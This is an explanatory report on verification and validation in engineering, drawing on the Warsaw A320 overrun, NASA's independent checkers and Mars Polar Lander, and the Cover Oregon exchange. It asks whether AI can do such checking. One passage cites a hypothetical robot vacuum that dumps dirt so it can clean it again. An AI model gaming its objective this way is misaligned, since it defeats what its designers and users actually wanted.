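# Can checking that we built the right system be delegated to AI?

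## Verification, validation and the gap between a specification and what was meant

Engineers verify and validate a system before they trust it. Verification is checking that the system meets its specification, the written or formal statement of what it must do. Validation is checking that a system that meets its specification is also the one its users and owners need in the world where it will run. A payroll program can pass verification but fail validation if every figure agrees with the specification, but the specification's author forgot about people who change jobs mid-month.

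The distinction is decades old, but it has become a practical matter again because AI can now do some of the checking. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and so becomes able to answer questions and write prose or code. An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, that let it carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Either can compare a program with a specification. Noticing that the specification is wrong is a different kind of job, because people often don't write down what they want from a system (their intent), and sometimes don't know it until they see the system working.

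### Boehm's two questions

The usual distinction between verification and validation comes from *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979) by Barry Boehm, a software engineer then at the American aerospace company TRW. The question for verification is "am I building the product right?" and for validation it is "am I building the right product?" This wording is from Boehm's 1984 version, and textbooks such as *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* still print it.

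In another 1979 paper, *Software Engineering*, Boehm argued that engineers have not done their whole job if they only turn an arbitrary set of specifications into a correct program. He had seen one team build an order-processing system with beautifully structured code but spend too little effort on deciding what the system as a whole was for. The result was less efficient, more error-prone and more frustrating than the clumsy manual system it replaced. Another well-structured program failed because it could not keep up with its users' actual workload, a problem that an early look at the workload would have revealed.

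The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) publishes the main standard on verification and validation, IEEE 1012. The current edition, 1012-2024 (IEEE, 2025), defines the two processes together. Verification determines whether the product of each development step meets the requirements set for that step. Validation determines whether the finished product does what it is meant to do and serves its users. The standard applies both processes to the whole life of a system, from acquisition to retirement, and sets minimum tasks for each of four "integrity levels", which rise with the harm a failure could do.

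An older edition, IEEE's *Software Verification and Validation* (2004), describes validation more fully. In it, validation includes evidence that the software solves the right problem, for example that it models physical laws correctly and uses "the proper system assumptions". The standard does not assign the work to any particular organization. Developers can do it themselves, and large projects often give it to a body that is independent of the developer in its technical work, management and finances.

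Verification can be nearly objective. If the specification is precise enough, two competent people who check the same program against it should reach the same answer, and if it is fully formal, a proof checker can do the job mechanically. Validation involves judging how well a system serves a real need, and reasonable people will judge differently. So engineers validate a system by building models of the requirements, putting prototypes in front of people and watching them use the result.

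Verification and validation both have to run throughout a project, though many textbooks put validation only at the start, as requirements analysis, and at the end, as an acceptance test. That would be enough if customers could state all their needs on the first day and then kept them fixed. But Boehm reported that at IBM's Santa Teresa software organization, a quarter of the average project's requirements changed during development. Some of that change comes from the project itself, since new software makes new things possible and people then want them. Tuning the system after delivery is not enough either, because Boehm found that users build routines around the faults of a poor system, and these routines are then very hard to change.

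In practice, engineers who set out to validate a system tend to verify it instead. Armstrong (2011), in *Validation*, gives examples from teaching and appraising systems engineers. Some organizations told him that they did no validation because the customer did it. When he asked students to name validation risks and early remedies, they mostly named technical risks and proposed extra testing against the specification. Few suggested visiting the site or giving an operator a prototype. In one case, engineers validating a maximum delivery time for messages discussed whether the limit conflicted with another requirement, which tolerated some lost data, but never considered whether the limit made any difference to operations. These are one teacher's observations, not a survey, but they are plausible because engineers usually have easier access to the specification than to the user.

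### World, specification and requirement

The software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out the logic behind the distinction in the 1990s. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, begins by observing that requirements concern the world and only incidentally the machine. The customer for a lift wants the car to come to the floor when somebody presses the button. But the computer can only switch a motor and read some sensors, and everything else depends on how lifts behave.

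Jackson lists some of that behavior. The sensor at a floor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor. If the motor then goes off, the car rises another 8 inches and halts. So a program that switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on will stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is good enough. Written as a formula, this is

W, S ⊢ R

where R is the requirement (the car stops at the floor), S is the specification of the machine (motor off when the sensor comes on) and W is the set of environment assumptions, the things that S takes for granted about the world, including how people will behave. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from W and S by deduction, with no further knowledge of the world. Jackson himself writes E for the environment; W, for world, is the letter in later versions.

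Now suppose a worn brake lets the car coast for 12 inches. It will stop nearly four inches too high, and people will trip on their way out. The program still satisfies S, so checking it against S won't reveal the fault, which is in W.

Verification shows that the program meets the specification, S. Validation has to establish that the assumptions about the world, W, are true and that the requirements, R, are what people want. Whether R follows from W and S is a matter of logic, which software can check once somebody has written all three in a formal language. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) calls this scheme the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula". Zave writes in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering* that, for requirements, the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

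Two of Jackson's remarks about W explain why it is hard to check. The first is that W has to describe the world as it will be once the system is running, and a new system changes the world around it. He singles out traffic patterns and human habits and skills as notoriously hard to predict. The second is that no manual defines the words people use about the world, as one does for a computer's instructions. In an airline's software, for example, it is unclear whether a cancelled flight counts as a "flight", or whether two legs on two different planes make one flight or two. Any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions.

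Researchers in AI arrived at much the same picture. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that accompanied a 2015 open letter on AI research, describe a verification theorem for an AI agent as having the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behavior satisfies requirements ψ". Here φ does the work of W, and ψ is a formal version of R. They see two ways in which a verified agent can still turn out badly:

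- The assumption φ is false, and the agent's behavior violates ψ.
- The agent satisfies ψ, and people still find its behavior highly undesirable. Either ψ was a mistake from the start, or satisfying ψ would have been harmless if φ had held.

Russell and colleagues illustrate a mistaken specification with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own dirt container, it will dump the dirt on the floor, clean it up, and repeat. The designers should have asked for a clean floor. Russell and colleagues add that such errors are everywhere in software verification, where writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code.

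They also conclude that "it is not possible to verify the specification". Verification compares two formal objects, the system and the statement it should satisfy. The specification has no second object to be compared with, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" or "beneficial". If somebody wrote one, the same doubt would apply to it. People can still examine a specification, argue about it, try it out and find faults in it, which is a large part of validation, but they cannot prove it right in the way that they can prove a program right.

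The specification φ is also harder to get right for AI systems. Russell and colleagues point out that engineers define the correctness of ordinary software relative to a fixed and known model of the computer, whereas a robot acts in an environment that its designer only partly knows.

### The Warsaw overrun of 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed in Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One passenger and one of the two pilots died, out of 70 people aboard (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw*, 1994).

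An A320 stops using ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. The spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift and press the aircraft onto its wheels, and the reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Either can be catastrophic if deployed in flight, so the aircraft's software blocks both until the aircraft counts as "on ground". The spoilers extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both legs are turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers need both shock absorbers compressed, whatever the wheel speed. The crew had no way to override the lock-out.

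Other aircraft had reported windshear, a sudden change in wind over a short distance, so the crew added 20 knots to their approach speed. They also banked the aircraft slightly against a crosswind, but by then a weather front was passing over the airport and the wind was blowing largely from behind them. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The aircraft was going so fast that its wings still carried much of its weight, and the left landing gear did not touch down until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds, the pilots pulled the reverser levers to full, but the thrust reversers did not deploy.

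Once the left leg was down, the spoilers were fully out within about two seconds and the reversers followed. The wheel brakes took about four seconds to start working. (The commission's report gives two different conditions for the brakes to start working. The narrative gives a wheel speed of 72 knots, and the technical description gives a fraction of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates.) The aircraft crossed the end of the runway at 72 knots. The commission calculated that it needed about 310 metres more than it had.

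The pieces sort as follows.

- R: the crew can use spoilers and reversers as soon as the aircraft is on the runway, and nobody can deploy them in the air.
- S: unlock the spoilers when both shock absorbers are compressed or both sets of wheels exceed 72 knots; unlock the reversers when both shock absorbers are compressed.
- W: an aircraft on the runway meets those conditions almost at once, and an aircraft in the air does not meet them.

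S is in the report, while R and W are reconstructed from the evident purpose of the lock-out. R follows from W and S, and nothing in the commission's findings suggests that the software departed from S. The first half of W was false for nine seconds, although the second half held, since the devices stayed locked in the air.

One could also say that an aircraft with one leg down and its wings still lifting has not landed yet. On that reading, W was true, the software met S, R held throughout, and the aircraft still went off the end of the runway. The mistake was then in R, which should have concerned the crew's need to stop and not the moment of landing. Either of the failures that Russell and colleagues describe can therefore explain the accident, and which one applies depends on what "on the runway" means, the same problem Jackson had with "flight".

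The Main Commission, however, named the flight crew's decisions as the cause, and listed the design of the aircraft and gaps in the operations manual as things that affected those decisions. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots against a limit of 10. The crew could still have broken off the landing and climbed away. In the commission's analysis, this landing differed from a normal one in its late touchdown and its excess ground speed, which lengthened the roll by about 40 percent. The aircraft covered 755 metres between the first leg's touchdown and the second's, more than twice the extra distance it needed to stop. Even so, earlier spoilers might not have saved it, because the runway was wet enough for the tyres to slide on a film of water.

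Validation still has to account for the crew. A designer who relies on pilots to respect the tailwind limit, or to arrive at a certain speed, is making an environment assumption about people.

### Five validation tasks

"Validation" covers several jobs that different people may do, and we need to separate them before we can usefully ask whether AI can take over validation. This report divides validation into five jobs. No standard uses this exact division, although each part has a counterpart in the engineering literature.

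*Finding out what people need* means learning what users, owners and anyone else the system affects want from it, including what they would not think to mention. For the A320, those people include pilots who have to stop on a wet runway in a shifting wind, and passengers who need the thrust reversers to stay shut at cruising height. A pilot asked to list needs might well not mention brakes that work when the plane lands on one leg of its landing gear, so somebody would have to ask about crosswind landings or watch some to discover that need.

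*Comparing the specification with those needs* means, in Pezze and Young's description, looking for discrepancies between actual needs and the specification as the analysts wrote it. NASA's software handbook has a useful list of what requirements should cover: what the system must do, what it must not do, and what it must do under adverse conditions. The A320's lock-out deals well with what the system must not do, but the gap appeared under adverse conditions. The Warsaw commission made the comparison after the accident and recommended that Airbus analyse whether crews could use spoilers and reversers in an emergency without meeting the "on ground" criteria.

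*Checking the environment assumptions* means finding out whether W is true. Part of W in this case is physics. After the accident, the manufacturer Aérospatiale confirmed by analysis that lift from the wings would prevent both landing gear legs from bearing enough weight until the aircraft had slowed to about 136 knots. Another part is human behavior, and two manuals contained some of the evidence about it. Lufthansa's allowed crews to add up to 20 knots when they expected windshear, while Airbus's allowed 15. Lufthansa's manual also had no method for calculating how much more runway the extra speed would require. Anyone comparing the manuals could have found the mismatch without a test flight.

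*Judging the system in use* means watching real people operate it in real conditions and deciding whether the result is good enough. The Warsaw aircraft had been in service since 1990 and had flown 6,721 cycles, each a takeoff and a landing. An ordinary landing loads both legs at nearly the same time, so years of routine service offered few chances to see the problem. The flight recorders then captured it second by second, but the recordings could not show whether a nine-second wait was a defect or a sensible precaution combined with bad flying. The commission had to judge that, and it mostly, though not entirely, blamed the flying.

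*Accepting the system* means that someone with the authority to do so decides that the system is right and may be used. This decision draws on the other four tasks but is not itself more analysis. Germany, where Lufthansa had registered the aircraft, issued it a certificate of airworthiness with unlimited validity on 25 April 1990, and Lufthansa made its own decision when it put the aircraft into service. By March 1994 the commission probably understood the failure as well as anyone, but it could only recommend that Airbus look into a change. It was up to Airbus, the airlines and the certifying authorities to decide whether to change the logic and whether A320s should keep flying with the old logic in the meantime.

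## NASA's independent checkers and the loss of Mars Polar Lander

It was only after the Warsaw crash that a commission compared the A320's landing logic with what crews need. NASA pays a separate organization to look for that kind of mismatch before launch, a practice called independent verification and validation (IV&V).

NASA's independent verification and validation (IV&V) program dates from 1993 and is based in Fairmont, West Virginia. NASA traces it to recommendations from the presidential commission on the 1986 Challenger accident, in which a Space Shuttle broke up shortly after launch, and from the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and had reviewed the Shuttle's software. A failed seal in a booster rocket, not software, caused the accident, but the commission wanted safety staff who did not answer to the managers of the program they were checking.

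Congress also directed NASA to send $10 million to West Virginia University for an IV&V facility, and NASA awarded the grant in January 1992, before the Council had published its report. These details come from SpaceRef's *NASA OIG*, a 2014 summary of an audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General.

### Three kinds of independence

The Council's committee explained what it meant by independence in a chapter of its 1993 National Academies report, *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*.

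Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in developing the system and form their own understanding of the problem, without influence from the developers. They should also have their own tools. Where that is impractical, as with compilers and simulators, they should test the shared tools separately, because a fault in a common tool can hide the same error from both teams. (Two AI models trained on much the same text raise a similar worry.)

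Managerial independence means the checkers belong to an organization outside both the developer and the program office managing the development. They decide what to examine, how to examine it, and which problems to pursue. The committee wanted them to give their findings to the developers and the system's managers at the same time, presumably so that nobody could soften the findings before they reached the managers.

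Financial independence means that someone outside the developer and the program office controls the checkers' budget. Otherwise, a manager who is short of money can divert the funds or use them to pressure the checkers.

Few projects have all three. The committee described four forms of IV&V then in use. The "prime integrator" in the table is the organization that manages the whole development, which may be the customer or a contractor.

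| Form | Who checks | Independence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | An outside contractor, or a separate part of the customer's organization, reporting to people not directly involved in the development | Technical, managerial and financial |
| Modified | A separate company that takes its direction and money from the same prime integrator as the developers | Some technical and managerial |
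| Internal | The developer's own staff, under different managers | Some technical and managerial, subject to the company's interest in profit |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, under the same level of management as the developers | None beyond the checkers' own diligence |

The US Navy used the classical form for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another checking it. For the Shuttle, IBM developed software and had an internal team, while two outside contractors did modified IV&V, reporting to NASA at the same level as the developers. Aircraft certification has an arrangement similar to the internal form, in which a manufacturer's employees check designs on the regulator's behalf, as Boeing's did for the 737 MAX.

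Air Force representatives told the committee that the further the checkers were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to arrive. They were describing their experience, not a measurement, but the claim is plausible because a checker who attends the developers' meetings can raise a problem the same day. However, the committee worried that peer pressure might lead such a checker to approve a bad group decision without noticing.

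### From selection to findings

The rules for choosing projects are in *SWE-141*, an entry in NASA's software handbook, and depend mainly on how serious a failure would be. Human spaceflight projects need IV&V, as do projects that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime or carry significant radioactive material. Projects costing between $250 million and $1 billion, and cheaper high-priority ones, need it if their payloads are also in risk class A or B, the two that tolerate the least risk. The head of a NASA mission directorate, such as the one for science, can add others. If the program cannot afford to cover a qualifying project, the project must pay for IV&V itself or get a waiver.

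The analysts should start no later than the System Requirements Review, an early milestone. They work out which parts of the software carry the most risk, negotiate a plan with the project team, and update it as the project changes. Their guiding questions are whether the software does what it should, avoids doing what it should not, and copes with adverse conditions. These match the handbook's list of what requirements should cover.

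To answer these questions, the analysts read the project's documents, roughly in the order in which developers write them. They compare the system requirements with the mission's objectives and with scenarios of how people will operate the system. Then they check the software requirements for correctness, safety and fault tolerance, trace the design back to those requirements, and look for errors and security vulnerabilities in the source code. They also run tests, and the program has had its own independent test capability since 2011. Much of this work is verification, because it compares one document with the next. Validation comes mostly at the start, when the analysts need their own view of what the mission is for.

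At milestone reviews and technical meetings, the analysts tell the project team about defects and risks, and they grade each issue by severity. The team can accept or dispute each issue. According to slides from an introductory course (NASA, 2014), projects accepted more than 90 percent of issues. NASA's managers use the analysts' evidence to decide whether the software is acceptable.

In the 2014 fiscal year the program had 45 civil servants, about 220 contractors and $50 million in funding, $39.1 million of it from NASA. Its largest published count of issues is for Mars Science Laboratory, the mission that carried the Curiosity rover. Over six and a half years the analysts raised 952 issues, 81 of them in the two most severe grades. In 22 years on the Shuttle they found over 100 issues in those two grades. NASA reported that the program closed 26 high-priority risks across 15 projects in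 the 2022 fiscal year.

The program compiled these counts itself, and the slides present them as evidence of its value. The acceptance rate suggests that most of the findings were real, since a busy project has little reason to accept mistaken ones. But the counts don't show how many of the 81 serious issues the developers would have found on their own. Determining that would require a comparison with similar projects that had no IV&V.

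### Money and staff

In most years NASA has selected more projects for checking than it could pay for. In 2014 it selected 17 and funded 13, according to the Inspector General's summary, and the other four had to accept the risk or reduce it in some other way. NASA had also spent more than $82 million over 20 years running the West Virginia building, which it did not own. The Inspector General advised NASA to consider moving out and spending the savings on IV&V.

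In 2025, President Trump's budget request for 2026 proposed a much larger cut to the program, from $43.3 million to $13.8 million, according to The Dominion Post's *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut*. NASA said it was consolidating its technical oversight and would keep software assurance for its Moon and Mars programs. Members of Congress from West Virginia opposed the cut. In January 2026, Congress passed a budget that reduced NASA's total by 1.6 percent rather than the requested 24 percent, according to a staff report by House Science Committee Democrats (2026). Both percentages are for the whole agency, so they do not show how much the IV&V program received.

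NASA then began to bring the work in-house. On 5 May 2026, the acting director of Goddard Space Flight Center, which administers the program, told staff that core positions would move into the civil service, starting at the Fairmont facility (message reprinted in NASA Watch, *NASA Wallops/ NASA IV&V*, 2026). By August, NASA had hired 51 civil servants there (NASA, 2026). This need not make the checkers less independent, because under the Research Council's definitions even classical IV&V can be done by the customer's own staff, as long as they report to people not directly involved in the development.

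One of the new civil servants, Fletcher Newell, interned with teams that explored how to use generative AI in mission assurance, and he now helps guide NASA's adoption of AI. NASA's profile of him gives no results from that work. It credits him with finding more than 70 issues in two spacecraft projects but doesn't mention whether he used AI to find them.

### A false touchdown

Mars Polar Lander arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999. It should have landed near the south pole and begun transmitting 24 minutes later, but no signal came. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a board to find out why. The board's findings are in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (2000).

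Aviation Week's *NASA LACKS IV&V* reported that, according to NASA's Inspector General, neither Mars Polar Lander nor Mars Climate Orbiter, both lost in 1999, had gone through independent verification and validation (IV&V), because money was tight. NASA's senior managers had called for IV&V on all of the agency's software that same year. But SpaceRef's *NASA OIG* (2003) reported that the Inspector General had found in 2003 that NASA was still not making sure every applicable project was assessed for IV&V. The lander's loss is therefore an example of what a developer's own checks can miss, but it cannot show whether independent checkers would have done better.

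The lander had to shut down its engines within 50 milliseconds of touching the ground, or it might tip over. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and treated two successive "touchdown" readings from one leg as a landing. JPL reconstructed what probably happened next:

1. At about 1,500 metres, with the lander still on its parachute, the legs swung out. The jolt set off at least one sensor for a few hundredths of a second.
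2. That was long enough for two successive readings, so the program recorded a touchdown for that leg.
3. The false signal died away, but the program did not erase the record.
4. At 40 metres the program checked for sensors that were stuck on. None was, so it treated them all as healthy and enabled engine shutdown.
5. With a touchdown on record, a healthy sensor and shutdown enabled, the program cut the engines. The lander was then descending at about 13 metres per second and hit the ground at about 22, or 50 miles per hour.

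A single line of code that resets the touchdown record to false would have prevented this, and engineers added it to the software for the lander planned for 2001. They also deployed that lander's legs twice in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. Both times, at least one of the three legs gave a false signal that would have shut the engines down. A false signal always produces two successive readings if it lasts at least 20 milliseconds. Between 10 and 20 milliseconds, the result depends on the timing, and a signal shorter than 10 milliseconds never produces two.

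The spacecraft sent no data during its descent, so the board could not rule out other causes, but it had "little doubt" about this one.

### The sentence that did not reach the programmers

The engineers who wrote the system requirements had tried to guard against early shutdown. They required that use of the sensor data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface", which the project later changed to 40 metres. When the project wrote the software specification from these requirements, it carried over all the touchdown requirements except that sentence.

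The software specification therefore required the program to read the sensors throughout the descent and to signal a landing after two successive touchdown readings from a healthy sensor. The project derived its tests from the same specification, so no test covered the missing requirement. The program met the software specification but not the system requirements, so one could reasonably call this a failure of verification at a higher level.

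Restoring the sentence might not have been enough, though. The program did block engine shutdown until the lander was down to 40 metres. Above that height it stored a reading without acting on it, and a programmer could honestly have believed that storing a reading was not "use". Jackson had the same trouble with the word "flight", and "use" is an even plainer word. The people who wrote the requirement wanted to exclude every kind of false signal but did not write that down, and a programmer who did not know about the jolt from the legs would have had no reason to read the sentence their way.

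Some people did know about the false signal, because a test of the legs on 16 June 1997 had produced it. Two weeks later the software team went through the touchdown code together in a walkthrough, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. In the terms of the first section, W included the assumption that a sensor reports touchdown only when a leg is on the ground. The programmers were relying on that assumption, and the mechanical engineers had evidence that it was false. The board suspected that the test results had not reached the software team in time. It added that a systems engineer who did hear of them might have thought the height rule already dealt with the problem.

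Sudden changes in the processor's workload had caused trouble on previous missions, so the requirements called for sensor sampling to begin well before landing to keep the load constant. If the program had started reading the sensors at 40 metres, the false signals would already have passed.

### Tests that came close

On 4 June 1998 engineers deployed the legs of the actual spacecraft with the touchdown software running. But an error in a drawing had left the sensors miswired, and the software registered nothing, even when technicians pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing. The team corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads again, and this time the sensors worked. But the team did not repeat the leg deployment, which the board thought might have exposed the fault.

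Another test simulated a sensor that was permanently on. The software identified it as bad, ignored it and landed correctly using the others, which gave the engineers some confidence in the design. They did not simulate a sensor that came on briefly and went off again.

The board found a second fault in the same software that had gone undetected for a similar reason. If the lander's radio receiver failed during the descent, the software was supposed to switch to a backup after a period without commands from Earth. But after landing, it would start counting that period only once it had received a command, which was impossible with a broken receiver. In every relevant test, the engineers had sent a command after the simulated landing to set up the test, which assumed a working receiver. This fault probably did not cause the loss, and in some cases a later command sequence could have made the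 switch anyway.

The last chance came after the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, when JPL assembled more than 50 senior technical experts to look for ways the landing could fail. They listed a premature touchdown signal among the possible failures. Lockheed Martin Astronautics, which built the lander, described how it had designed and tested the software, and the experts were satisfied. Their final report is dated 1 December 1999, two days before the landing.

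This part of the case counts most against the hope that an outside reviewer is enough. JPL's experts worked for a different organization from the developers and asked the right question, but they relied on the developers' account of the software on this point, so they lacked technical independence in the Research Council's sense. An analyst who checked the software specification for the 40-metre rule would have had a good chance of noticing that it was missing. A language model could plausibly do this too, because it requires only comparing two documents and no knowledge of Mars. But somebody had to test the legs to learn that they set off the sensors, and then tell the people writing the software.

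A test of the 2001 lander finally revealed the fault by accident. An engineer pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early, realized his mistake and let go. Later in the run, the engines shut down before the simulated landing.

The engineers behind the system requirements did the first of the five validation tasks when they determined that touchdown required a prompt shutdown that no faulty sensor could trigger early. Lockheed Martin's walkthroughs were supposed to compare the specification with that need, since one of their stated purposes was to confirm that the requirements were correct. Mechanical engineers tested the crucial assumption about the environment and found evidence against it, but nobody acted on the result. Ground tests and simulations had to stand in for judging the system in use, because the lander could land only once. JPL and NASA were responsible for acceptance.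 IV&V analysts would have given them a second comparison of the documents and a second look at the assumptions, but the decision to fly would still have been theirs.

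## Oregon's health insurance exchange and the warnings nobody acted on

Mars Polar Lander flew without independent checkers. Oregon's health insurance exchange had outside reviewers for almost two years before it was due to open, and they correctly identified most of its problems. The website still failed to open to the public on 1 October 2013, and Oregon gave up on it the following April.

A health insurance exchange is a marketplace where people compare plans, find out whether they qualify for help with the cost, and enroll. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required an exchange for every US state. A state could build its own or leave the job to the federal government, and Oregon chose to build its own. The Oregon Health Authority, a state agency, would develop the technology, and a new public corporation, Cover Oregon, would run the exchange. Oracle supplied the software and the consultants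 who adapted it.

In January 2014 the governor's office hired the consultancy First Data to find out what had gone wrong. Its report, *Cover Oregon Website Implementation Assessment* (2014), draws on 67 interviews and more than 3,200 documents. The report is weakest on Oracle, which let First Data interview only one executive, who had joined the project in November 2013.

### Two years of red ratings

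The state had hired another consulting firm, Maximus, for "quality assurance". Its analysts interviewed staff, attended meetings and rated each area of the project, with red for high risk. They reported monthly to Cover Oregon and, until it took control of the project in May 2013, quarterly to the Health Authority. Maximus took no part in building the system and dealt directly with the state's Department of Administrative Services. But the main readers of its reports were the managers it was criticizing, so its managerial independence was partial at best.

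First Data quotes the Maximus reports at length, as does an article from a Portland television station, KATU's *Audit reports chronicle Cover Oregon’s failure* (2014). These were some of the main warnings:

| Date | What Maximus reported | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | The state is taking on a main contractor's risks, and the deadline has no basis in technical estimates | Went ahead without a main contractor |
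| March 2012 | No approved requirements have enough detail | Began a 60-day effort to write them |
| August 2012 | Every category in the monthly status report is red | Formed a working group |
| November 2012 | Parts of the scope are still not fixed or under control | Had a formal process for changes by early 2013 |
| February 2013 | The project needs a realistic schedule, and managers should consider fewer features, more capacity and more time | Wrote that the date had long looked unreasonable, but kept it |
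| May 2013 | The scope must be final as soon as possible | Had set aside 34 pieces of functionality by 19 July |
| September 2013 | Each release adds defects, and Cover Oregon should withhold payment from Oracle until lawyers review its performance | Cut the planned opening to the first five or six pages of the application, for agents and community helpers only |

Managers did respond to most of the findings, although Maximus often thought their responses were too weak to close the risk. They did not give up the planned opening date until three days before it.

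### Defects, and requirements that would not settle

Some of the findings were about verification. Cover Oregon's staff were due to test the finished system from April to early September 2013. Development ran late, so this testing didn't begin until June and was still incomplete on 1 October. Nearly half the tests found defects, and many test scripts had not been run by August. Testers were supposed to run 780 tests in one week of September. By KATU's count, they ran 74, all of which failed.

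Oracle's own progress figures also showed that the software was late. On 1 May, when it should have been finished, Oracle estimated that it was 77 percent complete and would take 7,408 hours in total. By 21 August the programmers had worked 7,911 hours, more than the entire May estimate, but the estimate had grown by 1,575 hours, so the software was only 88 percent complete. Cover Oregon's staff told First Data that they had "almost zero" sight of these figures.

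Other, earlier findings were about validation. Oregon wanted a single website where people could apply for private insurance, Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits such as food assistance. The state called this "no wrong door". According to KATU, Maximus pointed out in November 2012 that nobody had done a cost-benefit analysis of the idea, and estimated that the agencies' programs overlapped by only about 10 percent. In July 2012 it had also questioned a design that mixed personal and business accounts, which users might not want. First Data found several documents that defined the project's scope, but none that everyone had agreed on.

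Cover Oregon did some validation of its own. In August 2012 it brought in Deloitte Digital to mock up the screens and test them with users. Textbooks recommend this, but the work went on until March 2013 and, in one team member's words, "created so many new requirements". By one estimate it affected as much as 80 percent of the user interface. The detailed requirements were due in September 2012 but arrived six months late, and the schedule had no room for the changes that came out of user testing.

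Late requirements then made verification harder. Oracle said it missed deadlines because the requirements were vague or kept changing, and that it did not receive some test cases until mid-October 2013, after the exchange was due to open. Maximus said Oracle's testers did not fully understand what the system was supposed to do. Both complaints may be right, and a faster test team would not have solved either problem.

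### The opening and the bill

On 16 September 2013 Rocky King, Cover Oregon's executive director, told legislators that the exchange would open in stages. His presentation ended with "Bottom Line: We are on track to launch." On 28 September, with Oracle's leaders present, Cover Oregon tried and failed to take an application through the whole system. King said at the meeting that he was "pulling the plug".

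Cover Oregon first told the governor's office that the public would have to wait two weeks. By mid-November temporary workers were processing paper forms, the state had received 17,000 applications, and Oracle had assured King that the site would work by 1 December, according to The Lund Report's *Technology Delays Plague Cover Oregon* (2013). The site missed that date, and on 25 April 2014 the board voted unanimously to move to the federal website, HealthCare.gov. A staff report by House Oversight Committee Democrats attributed the decision to Oracle's failure to deliver and to the cost, risk and time of repairing the system.

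The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *State Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2015) that Oregon had spent $293.2 million of its $305.2 million in federal exchange grants by March 2015, including $78.5 million on information technology. First Data counted about $132 million in the Health Authority's orders to Oracle alone. The two technology figures need not conflict, because states could also pay for shared technology with Medicaid money. Oregon and Hawaii together spent about $84.3 million on moving to the federal platform, according to GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2017). Oregon was still using that platform when the Oregon Secretary of State (2026) audited its marketplace in April 2026.

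### Who could have stopped it

Maximus could only make recommendations. First Data concluded that none of the oversight bodies or experts had the authority to make the project follow their advice, or even take note of it. The Department of Administrative Services agreed with many of the warnings, but it had lost its say over the Health Authority's contracts in June 2011 and never had official oversight of Cover Oregon.

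Several other people and bodies did have power over the project, but each either had a reason not to use it or did not have the facts.

The executive steering committee was officially responsible for most of the key decisions. It stopped meeting formally in January 2013, and by September the project's decision log had nine entries.

Cover Oregon's board received only some of the Maximus reports and relied on King for the rest. Its policy was that King was doing his job properly only if the exchange was on track to open on 1 October, which gave him a strong reason to believe that it was. The board voted that he was in compliance through September 2013. On 17 October, with the site still closed, he again reported that he was in compliance, but the board disagreed.

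King briefed the legislature's oversight committee every month, but several of its members told First Data that they had never heard of Maximus's role. In September 2012 a state representative, Dennis Richardson, wrote to the governor, John Kitzhaber, about Maximus's latest report and warned of "Oregon's next multi-million dollar I.T. project fiasco". The governor's office then heard that the problems had been addressed. Kitzhaber has said that his aides did not tell him of serious problems until late October 2013, according to Government Technology's *As Cover Oregon Marks the One Year Anniversary of Go Live*. First Data's timeline shows that an aide told him on 30 September that the site would open two weeks late, so his statement is accurate only if that delay was not a serious problem.

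The federal government had the clearest power to refuse approval. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) paid for the exchanges and reviewed each one before it opened. Its rules required each state to finish all its testing first. GAO found that in August and September 2013 CMS conditionally passed all 15 states that had built their own systems, including Oregon, without making sure that they had finished testing. CMS officials told GAO that the reviews were not meant to be "pass or fail", and that states could fall back on manual processes. CMS also had overly favorable information. In February 2013 Cover Oregon's internal report rated scope, schedule and quality red, while most of the ratings sent to CMS were yellow or green.

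Oregon mostly paid Oracle by the hour, and under the explicit terms of some orders, Oracle did not have to finish the work to be paid. So even the contracts did not force the state to decide whether to accept the work, as payment on delivery would have done each time.

### The managers' explanation

Managers told First Data that they considered the red ratings normal for a project of this size on such a tight schedule. That view was more reasonable than it sounds. In the same round of federal reviews, Massachusetts had 1,170 open defects and Maryland had completed only about half of its user testing. Of the 15 states, 11 kept their own systems after the first enrollment period, so anyone who guessed in September 2013 that an unfinished exchange would manage would have been right about most of them.

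The ratings also couldn't show managers whether the project's governance was getting worse, because Maximus rated it red for more than a year. None of the warnings that First Data and KATU quote predicted a website that would stay closed for months. Staff expected the opening to be "bumpy" and planned for outages of a day or two.

King gave a second reason: "the Oracle leadership told me they'd be ready, and I trusted them." He added, "I let the dream affect my judgment." Oracle knew the state of its own software better than Cover Oregon did, and the Associated Press (2014) reported that a federal review faulted Oracle for not providing key information and Cover Oregon for lax management. But Oracle had been missing its delivery dates for a long time, and Maximus had recorded them, so by the summer of 2013 King was choosing to trust Oracle's next date despite that record.

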